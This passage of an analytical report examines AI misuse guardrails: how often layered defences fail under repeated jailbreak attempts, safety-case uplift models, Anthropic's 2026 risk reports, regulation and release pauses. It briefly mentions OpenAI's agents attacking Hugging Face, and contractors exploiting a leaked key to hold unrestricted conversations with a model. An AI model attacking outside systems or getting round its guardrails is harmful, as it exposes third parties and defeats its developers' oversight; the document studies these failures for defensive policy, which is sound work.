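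They suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for the silence, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Both find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better channels, but the terms of Anthropic's bounty support their complaint about secrecy.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect and grade reports, alert every affected company at once and let researchers publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, though developers don't have to act on them.

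## Estimating the risk that remains

Every guardrail lets some attacks through, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision requires estimating how often attacks will succeed and how much harm the successful ones will do.

### Three layers and a thousand tries

Suppose a product has three guardrails and each misses 10% of attacks. An attack succeeds only if all three miss it, and the probability of that is

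P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did).

If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, gets through. If one trick defeats all three, the second and third probabilities are 1, and 10% gets through.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss greatly increases the share of attacks that get past all of them. Suppose 1% of attacks use a trick that beats every layer, and the layers' other misses are independent. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but about 1.1% now get past all three, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. A developer can check for overlap by testing the second layer only on attacks that have already beaten the first.

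Repeated tries work against the developer too. An attacker with a 0.1% chance per try fails 1,000 independent tries in a row with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%.

The attacker will average one success but may get several or none, so the chance of at least one is below 100%. Even three fully independent layers would therefore probably fail at least once against someone who could try a thousand times without penalty. Bans, delays and detection make those attempts harder to carry out or less useful, as these invented cases show.

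| What the developer adds | What changes | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 tries | 63% |
| A 5% chance of a ban after each failed try | About 20 tries per account | 2% with one account, 18% with ten |
| A ten-minute wait after each failed try | 144 tries for someone who gives up after a day | 13% |
| Monitoring that stops half of successful attacks before they do harm | The chance per try falls to 0.05% | 39% |

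Bans help most here, but only if new accounts are hard to get. An attacker with about 35 accounts would again have an even chance of succeeding. Delays deter people who lose patience and give the developer time to repair the weakness.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones aren't. Repeating a method that can't work doesn't improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each failure, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment, may do much better than the formula predicts.

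### From effort to expected harm

If an attacker has a 63% chance of getting one forbidden answer, the chance of a disaster is lower, because the attacker may need dozens of answers, then months of work, and may give up. A developer can argue that this risk is acceptable by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

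Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. Several of them work at AISI. The harm could be anything large-scale, though their examples mostly concern a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer argues that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths or dollars per year. This rests on three claims:

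1. The assistant can add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices along a particular route to harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. As long as the guardrails stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the added risk stays below the threshold.
3. The guardrails will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

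Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. The developer has to show that its forecast of the risk a month ahead is cautious and below the threshold, and that it can correct a problem within that month.

To make the forecast, experts first write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered, and paid testers then try to get the answers despite the guardrails. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without guardrails). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent.

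When testers would have lost their account, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their hours, because banning them would waste their time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The testers get at least the resources a novice would have, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets. They earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer.

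An uplift model then converts those hours into harm. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift.

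Experts estimate *p*(*t*) for an unguarded assistant, and the test results show how far the guardrails slow people down:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of dangerous requests the attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number they would have answered per day without guardrails, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time they spend evading the guardrails. With guardrails, attackers reach the same chance of success later, and some will have given up by then.

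Suppose, for example, that for every month of work with the assistant, an attacker needs another two months to evade the guardrails. A year with the guarded assistant would then get the attacker as far as four months with an unguarded one.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without AI | With unguarded AI | With guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
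| 3 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.065% | 0.48% | 0.09% |

With ten attempts a year and $10 billion of damage per success, expected harm is $65 million a year without AI, $480 million with the unguarded assistant and $90 million with the guarded one. The guardrails cut the harm AI adds from $415 million a year to $25 million. That $25 million comes entirely from the 5% of attackers who persist for a year, because the others do no better than they would without AI.

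If the threshold were $50 million, this developer could release the assistant. With 30 attempts a year instead of ten, the uplift would be $75 million, and the developer could not release it.

### Three months to respond

Clymer and colleagues give one numerical result of their own, from a simulation in which guardrails suddenly collapse. Novices start their attempts at random times. Once someone releases a universal jailbreak, the assistant becomes as helpful as if it had no guardrails. People partway through an attempt then progress faster, and the yearly rate of harm begins to rise.

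In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because making a weapon takes a novice a long time even with full help. The developer has promised to respond within one month, by repairing the guardrails or, if necessary, restricting access, so it has two months to spare.

The paper calls its one-month response time arbitrary, and its three-month figure depends on example settings for the uplift model. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in under three weeks suggests that a month is realistic once a jailbreak is known, but the developer has to discover it first. If attackers kept it secret for ten weeks, a one-month response would come too late. This is why the safety case has testers and a bounty programme looking for jailbreaks continuously after release.

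### Where the safety case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This approach works better for some assumptions than for others.

The hardest assumption to defend is that an attacker needs at least two weeks and benefits from only a fixed number of requests per day. This is reasonable for someone who asks a question and then goes to a laboratory, but not for an agent that makes thousands of tool calls overnight, or for the criminal who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The paper acknowledges that its approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and it leaves fast-moving threats as an open question. It also warns that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm, as there are in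 hacking. The safety case is therefore least useful for many of the attacks that agents have carried out.

Another weakness is that the model treats the number of attempts as fixed, and the simulation assumes that a released jailbreak doesn't change it. But a public jailbreak could easily encourage people who would never have tried otherwise. The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, so it would miss the added risk from an assistant that helped someone make a deadlier weapon in the same time.

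Considering only novices has become harder to defend since 2025. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it judged that the model without guardrails could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A developer of such a model would need a second argument to cover skilled teams, who can hire better jailbreakers and keep trying for longer than novices can.

Finally, the testers have to be at least as good as the attackers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a critical reading of Anthropic's August report, concludes that AISI finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than the company's other testing channels do. If one team outperforms the rest by that much, the others' results weren't a safe upper limit on the remaining risk, and AISI's may not be either.

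Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They warn that choosing the worst plausible value for every parameter can become "crying wolf" and burden developers for no good reason. The model is still useful because the developer has to state which numbers the conclusion depends on. A critic can then dispute the number of attempts or the testers' skill, which is more productive than disputing whether a product is "safe".

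AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions other options for developers. They can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without guardrails, or they can make society better able to withstand misuse, for example by protecting critical infrastructure. In some subjects, developers can no longer make the capability argument for the strongest models.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

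Anthropic published a real argument about remaining risk on 14 August 2026, in a report covering the period to 15 July. Its misuse chapters cover only chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd that the report's core threats don't include cyber risks, and the omission is striking because so much of the misuse Anthropic has caught involves hacking. The company apparently doesn't consider cyberattacks catastrophic enough on their own.

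Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could already make existing kinds of weapon, so AI mainly matters for everyone else. AI could help even well-resourced groups make novel weapons, though. thezvi correctly replies that making a possible task much easier still adds risk. In the uplift model, a shorter route to success raises the expected harm even from someone who would have succeeded eventually.

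Anthropic rates the overall risk as low but not negligible. For novel weapons, it breaks a catastrophe into three steps and gives a range for each:

- The chance that a given group attempts to make such a weapon is 1–10%.
- The chance that an attempt succeeds is 1–10%.
- The chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, is 5–20% per decade.

Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per group per decade, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, so the company seems to have assumed about ten such groups.

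The top of that range is about 0.2% a year, and calling it "low" is misleading. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By the same arithmetic, a 0.2% chance of such an event implies at least tens of billions, and the events Anthropic is considering are at least ten times as damaging. Estimating how much of this risk comes from Claude would require the same chain of estimates for a world without Claude.

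thezvi considers several of these numbers too low, especially the chance of accidental release. A more basic objection is that the chance of success depends on how much help AI gives. The second range should therefore rise as models improve, and a group that expects to succeed is also more likely to try.

The evidence on capability comes from realistic biology tasks, trials that measure uplift, comparisons with experts and experts' own impressions. Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. That isn't very alarming in itself, but an average speed-up can hide a few people who gained an ability they didn't have before. Anthropic argues that poor strategic judgement limits what an attacker could gain from a single conversation, but thezvi points out that a group might be stuck on one technical problem that a single answer could solve.

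Judgements like these can depend on very few people. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR found that the human tests behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. If each expert had a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous ability, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 13% with nine experts and 51% with three.

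### Gaps that no jailbreak test would find

Two admissions in the August report undermine the third claim of a safety case, that the guardrails stay in place. First, Anthropic left contractor traffic unfiltered for bioweapons content for about eleven months from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those filters. This gap involved roughly 50,000 people. Second, a small number of contractors found an exploit that gave them an API key for Mythos Preview, which allowed them to hold unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thinks the risk from the exploit was low.

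Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the guardrails. In the first case, an internal-use label on the traffic kept the filters from running, so no outsider had to remove them. In the uplift model, the evasion time *E*(*r*) for those 50,000 people was zero, whatever the testers had measured on the public product.

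Anthropic's main worry is that it may have made other mistakes of the same kind, and that seems right. A full estimate of remaining risk should therefore include the chance that a guardrail isn't running. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attacks when it runs but is off for 1% of traffic. About 1.1% of attacks then get through, mostly because the filter is off. Improving the filter so that it misses a tenth as many attacks would only lower the total to about 1.0%, while making sure it runs on all traffic would lower it to 0.1%.

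Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". The unfiltered traffic is a likely reason, since the gap was still open in February. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the change, but a verbal rating commits a company to little, because "low" has no number that anyone could check the risk against. The August report also narrowed the threshold for novel weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi expects companies to adjust their thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that looks harmless. In the safety case, by contrast, the developer sets the threshold first and restricts access if the forecast exceeds it.

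Outside review could make such ratings more credible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report and had access to non-public material. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so when the report came out.

### Rare catastrophes and everyday fraud

The risk from fraud and spam is much easier to estimate because they happen constantly. A company can tighten a guardrail for half its traffic, count the scams it later finds in each half, and see whether the change helped. It will miss some scams, but it can learn from the ones it catches, and a single miss doesn't cause national-scale harm.

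Raising the attacker's cost also works well against fraud, because most fraudsters want to make money. Suppose a scam costs $10 per thousand messages and brings in $50. A guardrail that raises the cost to $60 makes the scam unprofitable even if every message eventually gets through. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic isn't looking for a profit and may accept almost any cost.

A guardrail that stops 99% of fraud attempts removes roughly 99% of the losses. But if the same guardrail faces 100 independent attempts to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guardrail still prevents most of the expected harm, but a single success may do irreversible damage.

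Experience can't settle whether a catastrophic risk is as low as a developer believes. Ruling out a risk above 0.2% a year with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. So researchers have to build the estimate from parts. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters, including the number of groups with the resources and intent to attack and the number of people an epidemic might kill. Because there are few precedents, it draws on case studies, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

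Errors in the parameters multiply. If each of six parameters is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the final estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 15. If all six errors push the estimate in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of more than 700.

Even the number of attempts is uncertain. KEYT reports that Anthropic found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in a 30-day period. The company couldn't be certain of anyone's intent, so there may have been no real attempts among them.

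Comparisons between guardrails are more reliable than estimates of total risk, because the most uncertain numbers often cancel out. In the worked example, the guardrails removed 94% of the uplift, and that figure does not depend on the number of attempts per year or the damage per success. A developer can therefore have reasonable grounds to choose one guardrail over another while having very little idea whether the remaining risk is below its threshold.

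## Judging whether the industry is keeping pace

Nobody can add up every developer's remaining risk, but outsiders can judge the industry by checking whether companies have adopted the practices that older fields rely on. Software security, for example, has public catalogues of flaws, a shared severity score and customary deadlines for repairs. Plenty of software is still insecure, but buyers can find out which products have known flaws and how quickly their makers fix them.

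Six signs would show that guardrails for AI agents had reached a similar stage.

| Sign of maturity | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Common tests | Different companies' guardrails face the same attacks under the same conditions |
| Published results | Each product has public figures for attack success and false positives |
| Repair deadlines | A company promises to close a serious bypass within a set time and reports whether it did |
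| Shared incident reports | A company that catches an attacker quickly warns the others |
| Outside audit | Someone the company doesn't control inspects the guardrails as they actually run, against a written standard |
| Coverage of weaker providers | Small products and open-weight models, where a blocked attacker would go next, follow the same practices |

As of December 2026, the leading companies show some of these signs in part, and the industry as a whole shows none of them.

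### Common tests and published results

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, is the nearest thing to an official assessment. Its November 2025 update concluded that it was uncertain how effective guardrails were overall, partly because the field had few shared measures of how mature they were or how well they worked in practice.

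The update did include one comparison across companies, based on figures that developers had reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It showed that prompt injection was becoming somewhat less successful, though an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

On Gray Swan's more recent test, Fable 5.1 did much better than that, but attackers still beat most other companies' models about a quarter to half of the time. The two sets of figures may involve different attacks, so they don't establish a trend. If they are roughly comparable, though, most of the industry is close to where it was in 2025.

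FAR.AI's leaderboard does a similar job for common jailbreaks, but no shared test of guardrails seems to exist yet for long agent tasks.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating what frontier models can do. It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, but withholding the whole framework means that outsiders can't tell what counts as passing. Capability tests also measure how dangerous a model could be, not how well its guardrails hold.

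*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a proposal for federal rules, says that AI has "no common measuring stick". It would give government agencies six months to define hazard levels, each with its own required guardrails, like those the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities. This would be better than letting each developer choose its own levels. But AI hazard levels would need frequent revision as other models improve, whereas the hazard from a nuclear material changes little from year to year.

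Published results are even scarcer outside the largest companies. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%).

Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A test of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the company that builds the agent decides which tools it has, what it can reach and when it must ask permission. A model that resists 99% of planted instructions in one product may do much worse in another that lets it read the whole web and send email.

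Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% replied, and just four companies offered substantive comments. The researchers recorded what companies had published and didn't test anything, so the other products may have guardrails that weren't disclosed. A customer choosing between these agents would mostly have to guess which guardrails they have.

The largest developers disclose more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six categories. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests. Google DeepMind was the other company in the top group. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it has little reason to flatter any of them. However, the grades cover transparency, governance and research as well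 as working guardrails, so a company could earn a good grade and still have a classifier that is easy to bypass.

Disclosure also tends to leave out details an outsider would need. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 20 organisations in an international reporting scheme. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls affected real outcomes.

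### Repairs and incident reports

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Jailbreaks have no similar standard deadline, and no leading developer appears to have publicly committed to one. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in under three weeks in June, but the government had taken the model off the market, and the company might well have taken longer if it had still been on sale.

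A rule that gave companies days to repair serious bypasses and months to repair minor ones would be better than a single deadline, though it would require an agreed severity scale. Anthropic's June repair made the screen flag more harmless coding requests, and a company rushing to meet a single deadline would be tempted to over-block in the same way. The rule should also require companies to measure false positives before and after each repair.

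Companies have made more progress on warning one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, and in February 2026 it published an update on the threats and vulnerabilities they had shared. A private channel like this can be much faster than public threat reports.

The agreement covers only members, though, so it can't help them follow an attacker who moves to an open-weight model. A federal scheme may help somewhat. In June, an executive order created a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). It should help defenders fix software flaws that AI finds, but news of a stolen API key or a working jailbreak is a different kind of information and needs to reach different people.

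Companies also need to learn from their own incidents. According to research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues, even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. Such a company could handle an attack well without correcting the flawed assumption in its risk assessment that allowed the attack.

### Auditors with a start date but no finish date

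Of these signs, outside audit has changed most in recent months. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for all AI). They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

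The accord itself had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
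- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, it should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Hiring an auditor is a good first commitment because it is easy to verify. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will start a month before the companies' internal standards are due. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules without assessing whether those rules were strict enough. Axios summed up the administration's terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That is a little harsh now that outside auditors are coming, but it fits because they will apply the companies' own standards.

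President Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could eventually set a common standard, if it had the authority and the technical staff.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. They come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. GovAI argued in September that embedding assessors lets them examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems more deeply.

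An evaluator embedded at Anthropic might have noticed within a week that the company's bioweapons filters weren't running on contractor traffic. But embedded evaluators are a strong check only if they can publish what they find, and Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Leading developers and smaller agent products

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe how they will test their strongest models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Twenty had promised to publish one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve include all six signatories of the White House accord. The other six, Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic, didn't sign it. None of the twelve is Chinese.

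These policies share a basic mechanism, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes as identifying the main risks, setting capability thresholds, testing whether a model has reached them, and adding guardrails when it has. All of the forum's members have also outlined measures against biological misuse, according to its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

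The mechanism is sound, but most of the measures are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that the policies lacked clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and often didn't connect a capability to the real-world harm it could cause. They also cite a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their model weights from theft.

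Companies can also change a voluntary policy whenever they like. Three versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. An auditor checking whether the company kept its promises must first work out which promises applied at the time. Still, frequent revision is reasonable when models change so quickly, and Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each change.

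Smaller companies mostly build agents on other companies' models. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. This can help against some threats, because if those models' three developers screen for weapons and hacking, their screens can protect dozens of products whose makers have no safety staff. But a jailbreak for one model may also work in many products.

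The model developer can do much less about prompt injection, because it doesn't control the product's permissions. A small company creates the risk itself when it gives its agent access to a customer's mailbox, calendar and payment card. Such products need the fixed rules and narrow permissions that large companies can afford to test, but small companies are the least likely to disclose whether their products have them.

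Specialised tools are even less protected. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the main report's 2026 edition, says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards. Most of these are narrow scientific programs, but an agent can run them, so an attacker might need an agent that has safeguards only to operate a program that has none.

### How much time guardrails buy

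Open-weight models limit what a closed model's guardrails can achieve, because once an open-weight model can do something dangerous, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak a closed one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models and that the gap had narrowed.

GovAI's August 2026 survey of misuse safeguards helps to explain why. It covers five practices: filtering the training data, further training after the initial training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Monitoring and access control no longer apply once someone downloads the model, and that person can also train it to stop refusing requests. Researchers have tried to make models resist such changes through "unlearning", but others have reversed it by retraining on fewer than 100 examples.

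Filtering holds up better, because knowledge left out of training is hard to add later. Bengio and colleagues report that it may prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, more effectively than simple ones. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without ruining a general-purpose model. Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because a model trained without material on how software fails would be a poor programmer. The remaining practice, evaluation before release, can then only help the developer decide whether to release the weights at all.

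Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide release in April 2026. If open-weight models are less than a year behind closed models, people will be able to download something like it by about April 2027. The lag could be longer for hacking than for general ability, or shorter if developers successfully copy closed models' outputs, as Zhipu tried to do with Fable.

The delay is valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find many flaws, and defenders with early access fix 20% of those remaining each month. If attackers get an unguarded model after 12 months, about 7% of the flaws (0.8¹²) are left, but if they get it after six months, about 26% (0.8⁶) are left, almost four times as many.

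A guardrail that attackers eventually beat can still do a lot of good in cybersecurity, because a year's delay is long enough for a company to fix most of its servers. It does less for biology, where there is no quick equivalent of installing a patch and a year is too short to prepare a country for a new pathogen.

### Which rules are binding

The Australian Cyber Security Centre worked with the American agencies CISA and the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand to write guidance for organisations that use agents. The agencies recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also warn that gaps in security tools and the "immaturity of relevant standards" make the risks worse.

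In one of their invented scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the records look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

The US standards agency NIST and the non-profit OWASP offer more general guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out how an organisation should identify and manage risks, while OWASP publishes lists of the most important risks, including a list for agents. Both are useful to product designers, but neither sets a minimum level of performance for a guardrail.

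| Rule or standard | Who it covers | What it requires | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agencies' guidance, NIST and OWASP | Anyone who builds or uses agents | Good practice, such as narrow permissions | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | Safety teams, auditors, internal standards, board review | No |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Companies that choose to take part | Government review of strong models before release | Not on companies |
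| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation, plus risk management for the most capable models | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | A detailed way of meeting the Act's duties | No, but the duties are |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Yes |
| Bills before Congress | Frontier developers | Varies | Not unless they pass |

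The June executive order shows how industry pressure can weaken a rule before anyone tests it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day review window, which the signed version cut to 30. Fortune (2026) describes the result as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even 30 days would have been useful for Fable 5, since AISI was still improving its attacks when the model launched.

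The EU has the strongest binding rules for now. BISI's summary dates the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the code and similar frameworks would achieve their aims, and a few months of enforcement powers still provide very little evidence. The rules also focus more on assessing and documenting risk than on how well a guardrail must perform.

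Congress had not passed a frontier AI bill by early December, but the subject is no longer marginal. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority, according to Johnson.

### Models are changing faster than the rules

Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, or one every two to three months. Its repairs to Fable 5's screens arrived within about two months of launch, roughly keeping pace with the releases. Institutions are much slower. The White House accord allows four months between signing and the first internal standards, and its signatories may have released another generation of models by then.

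AI models' offensive skills are also still improving. In early December, the news site AIAIAI.FYI reported in *AI safety* that OpenAI's models had cracked what it called the hardest UK cybersecurity test. The site also reported that AISI had warned policymakers that monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves.

Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. Of the 30 agents in their own index, 24 had launched or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

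Some businesses now seem more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% said they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month could partly reflect differences in who answered, but even 56% is hard to reconcile with the cyber agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

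### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It announced or described three separate decisions, which some news reports ran together:

- Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment.
- It limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.
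- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

Only the release pause is directly about guardrails against misuse. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. It came within weeks of the release of Fable 5.2, so Anthropic evidently thought its classifiers were good enough for that model but not for later ones. The passage gives no figure for the standard or for how far short the classifiers fell.

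One reading is that the delay shows discipline. Under a safety framework, a company is supposed to hold back a model whose guardrails aren't ready, and Anthropic did so and said why. It had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its new shareholders might have preferred a new product.

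Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following from the teams that build the models. Reassigning staff costs more than publishing an essay and is harder to reverse quietly.

Anthropic may still have sacrificed little by pausing. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, and it had a three-week-old model on sale. A company in the lead can wait more easily than one trying to catch up. The rise in the share price doesn't prove that the pause did no harm to the business, since investors were reacting to the whole essay and perhaps to other news, but it makes the sacrifice look smaller.

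The other reading is that guardrails are falling behind, which is close to what Amodei wrote. Anthropic has published more on misuse classifiers than any other developer, and it led the Future of Life Institute's index. If its classifiers aren't ready for its next models, other companies' classifiers probably won't be ready for models of the same strength. A rival that releases such a model anyway would need better classifiers than Anthropic's or a lower standard, and the test results so far make a lower standard more likely.

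Both readings can be right, because a company can respond responsibly to a problem it hasn't solved. The evidence for a lag is stronger, though, because Anthropic had plenty to gain from appearing responsible but little from admitting that its classifiers fell short. Days before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But much of the criticism that Nolan describes concerns the use of AI to build stronger AI, so it is little help in judging whether the release pause was wise.

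Amodei hopes that other companies will follow, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", and he gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

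There is some evidence for this effect. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, although many of them had promised governments that they would publish one. Companies can also act out of fear, as well as by following others' example. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. No other developer appears to have paused releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough.

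A pause by one company also protects the public only from that company's models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model a month later with weaker screens, the pause will have delayed attackers by only a month. Open-weight developers will keep working in the meantime, though a model that nobody outside the company can use is harder for them to copy.

This is why Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It would also let the government block models whose capabilities have outpaced their safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this approach to capping the computing power used for AI research, because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. A regulator would need a way to decide whether a guardrail was good enough for a given model, and the industry hasn't yet agreed on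 a test for that.

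## Deciding how much to rely on guardrails

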